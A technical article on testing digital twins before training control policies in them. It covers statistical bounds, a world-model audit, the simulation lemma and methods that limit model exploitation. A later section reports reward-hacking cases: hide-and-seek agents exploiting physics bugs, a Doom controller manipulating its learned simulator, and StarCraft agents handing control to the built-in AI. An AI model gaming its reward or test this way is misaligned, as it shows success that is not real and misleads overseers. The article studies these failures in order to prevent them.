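A twin that predicts an average of 21.5 °C is wrong. The twin with the fixed leakage predicts 22.8 °C, which is inside the limits, so this test cannot refute it. If the fans had run at 80% on only 5% of the afternoons, the limits would be 20.2 and 29.7 °C. For a speed the baseline never used, they would be 20 and 30 °C. So the test is weakest for the new actions that a candidate policy is most likely to try.

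The economist Charles Manski published the basic bounds in 1990. Cornish and colleagues extended them to sequences of actions, so a tester can select runs by what happened along the way as well as by their starting state. A logged run counts if its readings stayed within the chosen range for as long as its actions matched the sequence. Cornish and colleagues also proved that no method can narrow these bounds without more assumptions. To allow for limited data, the test compares a confidence interval for the twin's average with one for the bound, and rejects the twin only if the two do not overlap.

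They applied the test to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, using hospital records of 11,677 intensive-care patients with sepsis. They chose hypotheses using 5% of the patients and tested them on the rest. The records covered each patient's first four hours in intensive care, and the actions were hourly doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The test covered 1,442 hypotheses about 14 bodily quantities. After correction for the number of tests, it rejected at least one hypothesis for 10 of those quantities, including 24 of the 94 about chloride in the blood. Pulse consistently gave values too low for chloride and skin temperature, and too high for sodium and glucose. A developer can use these errors to decide what to repair.

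Comparing the simulations directly with the records would have been misleading. For bicarbonate in the blood, the simulated averages were closer to the recorded ones in one set of treatments and patients, where the test refuted Pulse, than in another set, where it did not.

Pulse may still be wrong about the hypotheses that survive, and the method assumes that future patients will respond as past ones did. It also treats the runs as independent, which is plausible for thousands of patients. But a twin of one hall has data only from that hall, where hot weather lasts for days and the equipment ages all year, so its operator has far fewer independent runs than the log lists.

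The operator can get better evidence by changing the settings on purpose. In *A digital twin should make a risky claim* (*Nature Physics*, 2026), De Domenico, d'Andrea and colleagues argue that the term "digital twin" is losing its scientific meaning as it spreads. They would reserve it for a model that people can update, test against intervention and show to be wrong. This standard differs from definitions based on data links, since a twin could exchange data with its machine for years without anyone testing its predictions for a new action.

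In the hall, the operator could record the twin's forecast and then run the fans at 70% during randomly chosen hours. Choosing the hours at random removes the confounding. The twin with the fixed leakage predicts a rise of 3.3 °C at 70%, but the real rise is 4.1 °C. The 0.8 °C error is too large to come from sensors accurate to 0.3 °C, so the experiment would expose the flaw before any policy ran the fans at 50%. The hottest inlet would still be well below the limit, at 24.1 °C.

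### A simulator that predicted well and trained badly

All of these checks measure how accurately the twin predicts, on the assumption that a twin with better predictions produces better policies. Singh's audit, published in November 2026, tested that assumption on the Robotic World Model, a neural network that predicts the next state of the ANYmal D from its recent states and joint commands. A policy learns to walk by practising on runs of 100 time steps, or two seconds, generated by the network without a physics simulator.

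The developers had released their code, one trained network and a recording of 200 seconds of simulated walking. Singh rebuilt the network until its outputs matched the released module exactly, then trained new versions on the recording. Some were trained to predict one step from the true previous state, and others to predict eight steps in a row from their own predictions. The one-step versions were about 10% more accurate one step ahead, but their error was twice that of the eight-step versions at 100 steps and five times at 368 steps. Across 57 trained simulators, lower one-step error tended to go with higher error at 100 steps (rank correlation −0.50). A one-step test always starts from a true state, so it cannot show how accurate the simulator is when its input contains its own earlier errors.

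Compression produced a similar reversal. After Singh removed 30% of a network's weights, the network kept 90% of its advantage over a no-change forecast when predicting one step ahead, but only 39% at 100 steps. By 368 steps, it was worse than the no-change forecast.

The released network also estimates its uncertainty from the disagreement between five sets of outputs. This disagreement ranked predictions well by accuracy, but it was much too small compared with the actual errors. At 100 steps, only 4.6% of the true values lay within one predicted standard deviation, whereas a calibrated estimate would include 68%.

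Singh then trained policies inside the simulators and ran them in the hand-built physics model. A policy from the released simulator fell in 10% of episodes. Policies from three rebuilt simulators fell in every episode, although their imagined returns were higher, at 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, against 2.07 for the policy from the released simulator. The rebuilt simulators were trained on a recording that contained no falls, and at most 0.2% of their imagined episodes ended in one. The failed policies also reached states and issued commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the developers' own policy. An operator who chose between these simulators by imagined return would have picked a policy that fell in every episode.

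Singh next generated 6 million steps of new data in the physics model, including noisy and random motion, and trained simulators on them from scratch. The table compares the most accurate of these with the released simulator on held-out data from the same physics model. The last row shows how the developers' policy, which walks well in the physics model, performed when Singh ran it inside each simulator.

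| | Released simulator | New simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Error at 1 step | 0.122 | 0.087 |
| Error at 8 steps | 0.149 | 0.124 |
| Error at 100 steps | 0.354 | 0.280 |
| Error at 368 steps | 0.718 | 1.616 |
| Imagined episodes in which the developers' policy falls | 0% | 39% |

The new simulator was more accurate over the full two seconds that training uses, but a good policy still could not walk in it. No policy that Singh trained in a simulator built from scratch could walk either. Singh attributes these failures partly to two mistakes in the training set-up, which gave too little weight to some measurements and covered only a fraction of the data.

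In the last experiment, Singh fine-tuned copies of the released simulator on data from the physics model for between 5 and 320 training steps. All 18 copies predicted more accurately than the original at both one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 produced policies that failed. Twenty training steps at the original learning rate were enough to make a copy produce a failing policy. Only two copies had a lower error than the original at 100 steps ahead. The three copies with the lowest error at one step ahead all produced failing policies, and so did the three with the lowest error at eight steps ahead.

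Running the developers' policy inside each simulator best predicted which simulators would produce walking policies. In these runs, Singh measured how well the policy followed its commanded speed and how much the five sets of outputs disagreed. Across the 19 simulators (the original and its copies), the rank correlations for these measures were 0.79 and 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The correlation for error at 100 steps was 0.16, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

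Singh, an independent researcher, did the audit alone with AI assistance and without using a real robot. It covers one gait on flat ground, with simulated data and a physics model that Singh built. Training was short, so even the good policies fell often. Singh fixed the main tests in advance, and several were inconclusive, including the test of whether error at 100 steps predicts walking at all. The good result for the developers' policy came from a secondary test. All 19 simulators were also derived from the one the developers released, so the test may only measure how far a copy has moved from the original. The audit does show that lower prediction error, even over the full training horizon, is not enough to accept a simulator for training.

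The test needs a policy whose real performance is known, which a team with a new robot may not have. The operator of the hall can use the baseline policy. If it uses 5,760 kWh a day in the hall and 5,000 in the twin, or if it overheats inlets in the twin that stay cool in the hall, the twin is unfit for training a replacement. Matching results are weaker evidence that the twin is fit, because a new policy may lead to conditions that never occur under the baseline.

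### Correcting a twin that fails

According to Cronrath, engineers can deal with a mismatch by refitting the twin's parameters, adding a learned model of the error, or leaving the twin unchanged and adjusting its recommended settings by trial on the real system. The learned model estimates the discrepancy term δ. *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3* describes a twin that estimates δ from measured data and adds it to the physics model's output. In the hall, this method would correct the twin's predictions between 80% and 100% fan speed, but the logs contain no data for learning the error at 50%.

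In 2022, Cronrath and Bengt Lennartson compared 16 algorithms for adjusting settings. The test task was assembling sheet-metal car parts, which a fixture holds in place at 12 to 20 adjustable points. The twin calculates the best position for each point, but wear and damage make the real fixture differ from the simulated one. Each algorithm tried small changes to the positions and observed the quality of the result. Without measurement noise, ordinary optimisation methods that follow the local slope needed the fewest trials and gave the best results. With noise, most of them did worse, and a method designed for noisy slopes (SPSA) beat almost all the others. Learning-based methods were not the best either with or without noise, although Bayesian optimisation, which the two researchers count as learning, ranked highly on most measures.

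Reinforcement learning did little better in a related experiment by Cronrath, in which one fixture point was out of place. A neural network proposed corrections for each assembly, and a safeguard used the twin's setting instead if the proposal looked risky. Over 10,000 simulated assemblies, average performance improved by about 0.25%, but an average of 207 assemblies still fell below the safety limit of 95% of the twin's performance. In the worst case, the network took 2,000 assemblies to improve on the twin.

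Both studies used a fixed mismatch and a task without dynamics, so they don't show how learned corrections would perform in a hall where one action affects the next hour. Cronrath sees more promise in learning that adapts parameters inside the twin. Trial and error on the settings can also improve the real machine while leaving the simulator as wrong as before, which is another drawback for testing.

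### The order of the checks

The operator runs the checks that need the fewest resources first, and goes back to the simulator if any check fails. After any repair, the operator should start again from the first check, because Singh's fine-tuned copies became worse for training even as their short-range errors fell. Even if the twin passes every check, the operator still has to compare the conditions a candidate policy reaches in the twin with those the checks covered, and work out how errors in each step add up over a day, before releasing the policy.

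| Order | Check | What a pass licenses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Timing and units in the logs match the simulator's inputs | Fitting the parameters |
| 2 | Fits to different loads, seasons and fan speeds give the same parameters | Treating them as constants within those conditions |
| 3 | One step ahead on held-out weeks, the twin beats a no-change forecast | Forecasts of the next five minutes under familiar actions |
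| 4 | Over full held-out days, it still does | Forecasts of whole days under actions like the baseline's |
| 5 | The limits calculated from the logs do not refute the twin | Further testing, but no claim that the twin is correct |
| 6 | The baseline uses as much electricity and fails as often in the twin as in the hall | Training candidates in the twin, and comparing policies that stay close to the baseline's conditions |
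| 7 | Forecasts written down in advance match the results of random changes to the real settings | Predictions for those changes, in the conditions of the trial |

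## How small model errors add up over a run

Small errors in each simulated step can add up to a large error over a day. The simulation lemma uses the error per step to set a limit on the error in a policy's total safety cost. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the original version in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. It requires every transition probability to be accurate to within a tolerance that shrinks as the number of states grows. Later versions need only one error figure, however many states there are. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) gives such a version for safety cost.

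### The error in one step

The error figure comes from the total variation distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Suppose the server hall is in a particular state, the policy picks an action, and the hottest inlet can reach one of three temperatures five minutes later:

| | 24 °C | 25 °C | 26 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hall | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Twin | 70% | 20% | 10% |

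The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences, (10 + 5 + 5)/2 = 10 percentage points, or 0.10. It is also the largest difference between the hall and the twin in the probability of any event. The chance of 25 °C or more differs by this amount, at 40% in the hall and 30% in the twin. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and a distance of 1 means they have no outcome in common.

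In the lemma, ε is the average of this distance over the states and actions the policy visits in the twin. The average gives more weight to early steps because the discount factor γ makes early penalties count for more.

### From one step to a whole run

Let c_max be the largest penalty in a single step. The discounted cost of a run is then at most c_max/(1 − γ), because 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The derivation compares runs that are partly simulated and partly real:

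1. Imagine a run that follows the twin for its first k transitions and the real hall from then on. With k = 0 its average cost is the real cost C(π), and as k grows it approaches the twin's prediction Ĉ(π).
2. Raising k by one changes a single transition from real to simulated. The earlier part of the run stays the same, and the later part still follows the real hall.
3. If the total variation distance at that transition is d, the change moves a share d of the probability to other states. The remaining cost from any state lies between 0 and c_max/(1 − γ), so the average cost changes by at most d × c_max/(1 − γ), multiplied by γᵏ⁺¹ because the effect starts one step later.
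4. Adding up these changes for all k gives the full difference between twin and hall. The discounted distances add up to γε/(1 − γ), so

|C(π) − Ĉ(π)| ≤ c_max γ ε / (1 − γ)²

If the twin's distribution of starting states also differs from the real system's, by a total variation distance of ε₀, the limit rises by c_max ε₀/(1 − γ). Some papers, including *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023), include an extra factor of 2 in the main term, which makes the limit looser than necessary but still valid.

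The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because an error can happen at any step and then affect every later step. Only errors on the simulated path count, even though the real hall may end up in states the twin never visits. The hall can reach those states only by first leaving the simulated path, and the lemma includes the error at the step where it leaves.

### What the bound allows

With γ = 0.99 and c_max = 1, the weights of all the steps add up to 100, so a policy that overheated an inlet at every step would have a cost of 100. If ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01/0.0001 = 99, so testing in a twin that is wrong by one percentage point per step puts almost no limit on the real cost. With ε = 0.0001, the bound is 0.99.

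The same argument works without discounting for a day of 288 steps. If the average distance is at most ε at each step, the average number of overheated steps differs between twin and hall by at most ε × 288 × 287/2, or 41,328ε. The chance that a day fails differs by at most 288ε. The second limit grows more slowly with run length because a day counts as one failure no matter how many steps overheat.

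| ε | Discounted cost (maximum 100) | Overheated steps per day (maximum 288) | Chance that a day fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | no limit below 288 | no limit below 100% |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 41 | 29% |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 4.1 | 2.9% |
| 0.00001 | 0.099 | 0.41 | 0.29% |

Suppose the candidate never overheats an inlet in the twin. The operator then needs an ε below about 1 in 83,000 to conclude that the hall averages at most 0.5 overheated steps a day, and below 1 in 28,800 to conclude that at most 1% of days fail. With any ε above zero, the operator cannot rule out a failed day, because the remaining error may be the failure itself.

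Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the usual derivation overcounts. It adds ε at every step, so with ε = 0.01 the twin and the hall have nothing in common after 100 steps, and the total keeps growing after that. Lobel and Parr instead track the share of probability on which the two still agree. This share falls by a factor of at most 1 − ε per step and never goes below zero. For c_max = 1 and known penalties, their bound is

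1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

This gives 49.7 for ε = 0.01 and 0.98 for ε = 0.0001. They also proved that no smaller bound is possible under their assumptions, but they assume the error is at most ε in every state, whereas the lemma above limits only the average error.

The real cost can be 99 even when the average distance, ε, is 0.01. Suppose the candidate's first action switches the hall to a different cooling circuit, which starts in the twin but never in reality. The distance is 1 at that step and 0 at every later step of the simulated run. The first step carries 1% of the weight, so ε is 0.01. The twin predicts a cost of 0, but the real hall overheats at every step after the first, at a cost of 99. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) also warns that a model can be 99% accurate on average and wrong about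 one crucial transition.

### A failure that the twin leaves out

Even the smaller figures in the table can be realistic. Suppose the fan controller has a 1 in 10,000 chance of locking up at each step, and an inlet then stays above 27 °C until a technician resets the controller at midnight. If the twin lacks this fault but is otherwise perfect, it predicts no failures, however many days the operator simulates.

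In the real hall, the chance of a day without a lock-up is 0.9999²⁸⁸, or 97.2%, so about 2.8% of days have one. The chance of at least one lock-up in a 30-day month is 58%. The hall averages 4.1 overheated steps per day, almost exactly the upper bound for ε = 0.0001. Lobel and Parr use the same structure, a small chance per step of entering a bad state and never leaving it, to prove that their bound is tight.

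If an automatic reset ended each lock-up after one step, the same share of days would fail, but the average would drop to 0.03 overheated steps per day, less than 1/140 of the bound. The bound is therefore accurate when one mistake spoils the rest of the run, but far too high when the system recovers.

### When errors die out

Real halls recover from many disturbances. If an inlet is slightly warmer than the twin predicted, the cooling usually brings it back. The total variation distance can't capture this, because it doesn't depend on how far apart two outcomes are. If the twin predicts exactly 24.0 °C and the hall reaches exactly 24.1 °C, the distance is 1, the same as if the hall had reached 40 °C. For a twin that is 0.1 °C off at every step, the lemma's limit would be 9,900, even though the quantity it limits can't exceed 100.

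Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, use the Wasserstein distance instead, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example it is 0.1 °C. Their bound also needs a Lipschitz constant, K, which limits how strongly one step can amplify a difference. If two runs start a step 1 °C apart, they end it at most K °C apart. When the twin's error in a single step is at most Δ, its error after n steps is at most

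Δ × (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

K can be either the twin's constant or the real system's, whichever is smaller. With Δ = 0.1 °C, the limits are:

| K | Error after one hour (12 steps) | Error after one day (288 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 °C | 1.0 °C |
| 1 | 1.2 °C | 28.8 °C |
| 1.02 | 1.3 °C | about 1,500 °C |

If K is below 1, the error never exceeds Δ/(1 − K), however long the run. With K = 0.9 and no randomness, the operator can use this bound as a safety margin. If every inlet stays below 26 °C in the twin, every inlet in the hall stays below 27 °C. This kind of argument can support a worst-case claim, which the simulation lemma cannot do unless ε is zero.

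The theorem covers a fixed sequence of actions. To apply it to a policy, an engineer has to treat the policy as part of the system, so K depends on the policy too. A policy that speeds up the fans when an inlet gets warmer lowers K, but one that overreacts and alternates between too much cooling and too little can raise it above 1.

A stable system may also amplify a disturbance before it fades. A lemma in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) accounts for this by multiplying the effect of every past disturbance, which shrinks geometrically with time, by a constant C. The total error remains bounded, but it can be C times as large as an estimate based on the decay rate alone.

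Asadi and colleagues extend their result to the discounted total of a penalty that changes by at most K_R per degree. The error in this total is at most γK_RΔ/((1 − γ)(1 − γK)), provided γK is below 1. This limit doesn't apply to the hall's own penalty, which jumps from 0 to 1 at 27 °C. The operator can replace it with a stricter penalty that rises evenly from 0 at 26 °C to 1 at 27 °C, so that K_R = 1. With K = 0.9, the total can then be off by at most 9.1 out of a possible 100 if the model's error is 0.01 °C per step, and by at most 91 if it is 0.1 °C.

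### Whether anyone can measure the constants

These bounds depend on accurate values of K and Δ, and researchers disagree about how easy those are to obtain. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) calls its Lipschitz assumption "not restrictive", on the grounds that the constants can be estimated from data. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) also estimates the constants, and uses them to extend a learned error function to states outside the sample. Its samples come from a mathematical model and a simulator, which researchers can run in any state they like, but an operator can't do that with a working server hall.

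A Lipschitz constant estimated from samples may be too low, because the constant is a maximum over all states and the samples may miss the place where it occurs. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) explains that, unless every point has been sampled, data can give a lower confidence bound on the constant but no upper bound. The lower bound approaches the true value as data accumulate, so it can serve as an estimate, but a safety argument requires an upper bound.

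The twin with the fixed air leakage shows how this can go wrong. At 80% fan speed, the lowest in the logs, it predicted a temperature 0.3 °C too low. Within the logged range, its error changed by at most 0.043 °C per percentage point of fan speed. If that limit held down to 50%, the error there would be at most 0.3 + 30 × 0.043 = 1.6 °C. The twin predicts 24.6 °C at 50%, so the hottest inlet would reach at most 26.2 °C and the candidate would pass. The actual error is 3.4 °C and the inlet reaches 28 °C, because at 50% the error changes more than five times as fast as anywhere in the logs.

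For some systems, no useful constant bounds how much a small difference in state can change the total reward. Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot at the edge of its balance, where a slight push to one leg can decide whether it falls. A tiny difference in state then leads to a very large difference in total reward. They consider the usual assumption, that a policy's expected total reward varies smoothly with the state, hard to verify in practice. *SPiDR* (2025), a method for training safe policies in simulation, makes this assumption about both rewards and costs.

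Han and Feng (2026) give a more recent bound in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*. They train a policy in many simulated environments, along with an encoder that infers from a few real observations which kind of environment the policy is in. If d is the cost limit used in training, the real cost is at most d + L × (error of the encoder's estimate), where L is again a Lipschitz constant. The method makes the policy more cautious while this error is large. On a navigation task with a limit of 10, the policy's average cost in new simulated environments was 8.9, against 29.6 for a policy trained under a single set of conditions. But Han and Feng calibrate L and the encoder's error in simulation, and assume that the real environment lies within the range of the training environments, so the bound will be wrong if the twin's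 physics is wrong throughout that range.

Engineers can sometimes derive an upper limit for K from physics, for instance from the heat capacity of the air and equipment in the hall. They still need a reason to believe that the derivation includes everything that matters.

### Errors where the new policy goes

In the simulation lemma, ε is an average over the candidate's path, but the logs record the baseline's path, which may be quite different. Suppose the total variation distance between the twin and the hall is 0.0001 at the fan speeds the baseline uses and 0.5 at half speed. Averaging over the logs gives ε = 0.0001 and a bound of 0.99. For a candidate that runs the fans at half speed 30% of the time, ε is about 0.15 and the bound is far above the maximum cost of 100.

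If the candidate visits each combination of state and action at most κ times as often as the baseline does, its average error ε is at most κ times the ε measured on the baseline's logs. With κ = 20, a logged ε of 0.0001 means the candidate's ε could be as high as 0.002, which raises the bound from 0.99 to 19.8. If the candidate takes even one action that the baseline never takes, no finite κ exists.

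Other bounds add a term for the difference between the candidate and baseline policies. Fan and Ramadge quote one that Janner and colleagues published in 2019. Its term depends on the largest total variation distance between the policies' action choices in any state. Suppose the twin is perfect on the old data, and the candidate differs from the baseline in at most 1% of its choices in every state. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the bound on the error is 400, although the total discounted reward can be at most 100. Fan and Ramadge replace such maxima with averages, which helps when the policies differ only in rare states. They also recommend keeping the new policy close to the one that collected the data.

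A candidate that stays close enough for these bounds to help may save little electricity. Training can also produce a candidate that exploits the twin's errors by reaching states where the twin is wrong. Dann and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a simulator's error in the states that good or adversarial policies reach.

They also note that some errors don't matter. In their example, a television shows static in the background of a scene. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the scene badly but can still predict every policy's total reward perfectly. Total variation distance counts such harmless errors in full, so a large ε doesn't prove that a twin is unfit.

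The operator can use the twin to list the states a candidate is likely to visit, but needs real measurements to estimate the twin's error in those states. For rare faults, this takes a lot of data. Even if lock-ups were independent of each other and equally likely in all conditions, the operator would need about 30,000 steps (104 days) without a lock-up to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 steps.

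### What no bound covers

The simulation lemma assumes that the twin and the real system have the same states, actions and penalties, and differ only in their transition probabilities and starting states. If the state omits how clogged the filters are, the same temperatures and fan speeds lead to different results in spring and autumn, so the hall has no single set of transition probabilities to compare with the twin's. An ε measured in spring may therefore be too low by autumn.

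The lemma covers a missing failure mode, such as the lock-up, as long as ε includes it. But an engineer who estimates ε from logs that contain no lock-up will get a figure that is too low, and the bound calculated from it will be false even though the mathematics is correct.

The bounds also cover only the harm that the penalty counts. If the candidate cools the water so far that moisture condenses on the servers, the penalty stays at zero in both the twin and the hall. If the operator calculates the penalty from an inlet sensor that reads 2 °C too low, a server can overheat unnoticed even if the twin matches the hall perfectly.

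Tangri and Calliess use the simulation lemma to estimate how much real data a candidate will need to pass their test. They do not rely on the lemma for safety, because the test uses evidence from the real system and remains valid however inaccurate the simulator is.

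## How an optimiser exploits flaws in the twin, and training methods that limit it

An operator who trains many candidates and releases the one with the best score in the twin will tend to pick one whose score is too good. Suppose training has produced 100 policies for the server hall, and each would really use 5,400 kWh a day. The twin's estimate for each policy has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 50 kWh. On average, the lowest of the 100 estimates will be about 2.5 standard deviations below the true value, so the chosen policy will appear to use about 5,275 kWh a day. Selecting the lowest estimate therefore leads the operator to overestimate the saving by about 125 kWh a day.

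The winner of 10 policies is overrated by 1.5 standard deviations, and the winner of 1,000 by 3.2. If the policies differ, part of the winner's lead is real. For example, if their true consumption also has a standard deviation of 50 kWh, the best of 100 looks 177 kWh better than the average policy, and about half of that lead is real.

Some of the error comes from chance, because each policy ran on a limited number of simulated days. The operator can remove this part by testing the winner again on new days. The rest comes from the simulator and recurs in every new rollout. Only errors that differ between policies affect the choice of policy. If the twin leaves out 100 kWh a day for lighting, every score is wrong by the same amount and the ranking does not change.

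### From selecting to steering

The problem can be worse with reinforcement learning, which keeps adjusting the policy towards higher simulated reward instead of choosing from a fixed list. A simulator error in the policy's favour raises that reward just as a real saving does. *RENEW* (2026) calls such model exploitation the central vulnerability of training policies in learned simulators.

The twin with fixed air leakage shows how large the damage can be. In the real hall, air leaves the cooling units at 20 °C and warms by 2/f² degrees at fan speed f, but the twin predicts a rise of 2.28/f degrees. Training that rewards low electricity use will slow the fans to 33% speed, where the twin's hottest inlet reaches 27 °C. The real inlet would reach 39 °C. The twin's error never exceeded 0.3 °C at the speeds in the logs, but it is almost 12 °C at the speed the optimiser picks. The optimiser can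 exploit this error without detecting it, because slow fans save electricity and the twin doesn't predict the overheating that would be penalised.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a better simulator could rule this out. It calls a simulator exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, that it ranks the wrong way round:

J(A) > J(B), but Ĵ(B) > Ĵ(A)

J is the return in the real system and Ĵ the return in the simulator. The paper proves that such a pair is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large, for example when it includes every small variation of some policy. The exceptions are simulators that rank all policies exactly as reality does and cases in which every policy scores the same. Restricting the choice to a finite list of policies does not guarantee safety either. An earlier theorem shows that, for any such list, some imperfect reward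 function can replace the true one without harm. The 2026 paper gives a counterexample to the same claim for simulators.

This result shows that a wrongly ranked pair of policies exists, but not that training will find it or that the mistake will matter, since the two policies might differ by only 0.1 kWh a day. The paper therefore also defines a version that allows mistakes up to a set tolerance, and uses Lobel and Parr's bound to derive a horizon within which no larger mistake can occur. Even a correct ranking does not guarantee safety. If the twin understates every policy's safety cost by the same amount, it ranks them correctly but can still pass one that breaks the limit.

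### Exploits on record

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, most told by the researchers involved. Several concern flaws in a simulator.

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published an experiment in which two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. The playground contained boxes, ramps and walls that the agents could move. In an early version without walls around the playground, hiders picked up a movable wall and ran away behind it forever. After the researchers fixed that flaw, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" on it to the hiders' shelter, which worked because an agent could apply a force to itself whether or not it was touching the ground. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall, where the seekers could no longer use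 it.

In a 2018 experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network on recordings of the video game Doom and used it as a simulator. A controller practised avoiding monsters' fireballs inside this network. It found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing during some runs and made fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which happens in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the controller had more ways to manipulate the network because it could read the network's whole internal state, which a player never sees. They also expected such a policy to fail in the real game, because it visits states far from the training data.

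Flaws in the software around a simulator can have the same effect. Researchers training teams of agents to fight battles in StarCraft II saw the rewards rise, but when they watched the battles, they found that the agents were leaving the area where they had control. The game's built-in AI then took over and won the fights. A twin of the server hall could contain a similar flaw. If the test software returns control to the baseline whenever an inlet reaches 26 °C, a candidate can score well by letting an inlet reach 26 °C so that the baseline takes over.

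In all these cases, people found the exploit by watching the behaviour, because the score indicated success. An exploit is harder to spot this way in the server hall, where running the fans at 33% speed with every inlet at or below 27 °C looks like an efficient policy.

### Measuring the bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, defined a measure of this overestimation and used it to decide when to stop training. They worked with domain randomisation, which trains one policy in many versions of a simulator. Each version's masses, friction coefficients, delays and other parameters are drawn at random from a distribution the engineer chooses.

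Let J̄(π) be a policy's average return over the whole distribution, and Ĵₙ(π) its average over the n versions used in training. Muratore and colleagues define the simulation optimisation bias as

bias = E[ max Ĵₙ(π) ] − max J̄(π)

where each maximum is over all policies and E averages over the possible draws of n versions. The bias can never be negative. The policy that is truly best gets the right score on average, and in every draw the winner scores at least as well as that policy.

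Suppose half of all possible halls are leaky and half are tight. Policy X uses 5,200 kWh a day in a leaky hall and 5,400 in a tight one, and policy Y does the reverse, so both average 5,300 kWh across all halls. An operator who trains in one simulated hall picks the policy that uses less energy there and expects 5,200 kWh a day, which is 100 kWh too low. Training across more randomly chosen halls reduces the average underestimate to 50 kWh with two halls, 37.5 with four and about 8 with 100.

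In a real problem, nobody can compute the bias directly, because the best possible policy is unknown. Muratore and colleagues instead estimate the optimality gap, which is how far a candidate falls short of the best policy. The estimate from n versions is too high on average, and the excess is exactly the simulation optimisation bias, so pushing the estimate down limits both. Their algorithm, SPOTA, works as follows:

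1. Train a candidate in a set of randomly drawn simulators.
2. Draw a new set and continue training from the candidate in that set alone, which gives a reference policy. Repeat this for several sets.
3. Run the candidate and each reference policy in the reference's own simulators, with the same starting states and sensor noise, and record how much better the reference does. If it does worse, use a better reference policy if there is one, and otherwise record zero.
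4. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the average of these differences. If it is below a chosen threshold, stop. Otherwise, start again with more simulators.

If further training in new simulators gains little, the candidate is probably not tuned to the peculiarities of its own set.

The experiments used a motorised plate that has to keep a ball at its centre and a cart that has to balance a pole. Policies trained in a single simulator with the manufacturer's parameter values succeeded in simulation, but on the real devices they failed in all but two runs with the ball and in every run with the pole. Policies trained with randomisation mostly worked on the real devices without any further training there. So did policies trained with EPOpt, an older randomisation method that lacks the stopping rule. The experiments are therefore good evidence for randomisation but little evidence of what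 the stopping rule adds.

The rule has other weaknesses. The training algorithm may miss the best reference policy, which makes the gap look too small. The rule also takes a lot of computing, because each round requires training a candidate and then several reference policies. The most serious weakness is that the confidence limit applies to another simulator from the same distribution. It covers the real device only if the distribution covers that device, which Muratore and colleagues say nobody can guarantee. The pole-balancing cart's real performance differed more from its simulated performance than the ball plate's did, and they suspected the cause was unmodelled wear on a plastic gear.

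### When the real system is outside the range

Randomisation can fail even if the real system is inside the range, because it usually limits only the average level of safety violations across the simulators. Suppose the limit is 0.5 overheated steps a day, and the policy causes none in nine simulated halls and 5 a day in the tenth. The average is 0.5, so the policy passes. If the real hall resembles the tenth, it will have ten times the permitted number. The operator can require the policy to meet the limit in every simulator, but that does not help if the real hall is unlike any of them.

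*SPiDR* gives an example in which the real system is only slightly outside the set. A policy chooses once between two actions. Either may lead to a state that, at every later step, yields a reward but also counts against a safety limit. The limit allows at most a 55% chance of reaching that state. In every simulator, the chance is 55% for the bolder action and 50% for the cautious one. Training picks the bolder action because it yields more reward on average and just meets the limit. In reality, the chances are 60% and 55%, so the policy breaks the limit, while the cautious action would have met it. The same example can be constructed however small the error is. Drawing more simulators would not help, because they would all underestimate the chances in the same way.

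Widening the range may still not account for the missing physics. In another experiment, the *SPiDR* team trained policies for a race car with a simple model of its motion and tested them in a more detailed simulator with tyre forces and motor dynamics. The policies trained with plain randomisation still broke the safety limit when the team widened the range of a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9.

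The server hall has the same problem. Separate fits to the logs gave values of the leakage parameter θ between 2.0 and 2.5, so the operator might randomise it over that range. A policy that meets the limit in all of these simulators can slow the fans to 36%, and the hottest inlet in the real hall then reaches 35.7 °C. To represent what happens at 50% speed, the range would have to include θ = 4, but there is no evidence for that value in the logs and it would be badly wrong at full speed.

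### Penalising disagreement

A policy can also learn to avoid states where the simulator is unreliable. Those states are hard to recognise without real data from them. Many methods compare predictions from several simulators and treat disagreement as a sign of error.

Two methods from 2020 apply this kind of pessimism to simulators learned from a fixed set of recordings. MOPO subtracts a multiple of the estimated model uncertainty from the reward at each step. MOReL sends the run to a bad final state as soon as the models disagree by more than a threshold. With MOPO the policy can still enter uncertain states if the reward is high enough, whereas MOReL treats everything beyond the threshold as a failure. Both rely on their uncertainty estimate being high wherever the simulator is wrong.

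*SPiDR* adds the penalty to the safety cost and works with any simulator whose parameters an engineer can vary. At each step of a rollout, it gives the current state and action to n simulators with different parameters. It then adds up the variance of their predictions over all the quantities in the state. If this sum is v, the training algorithm uses the cost

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + λ v(s, a)

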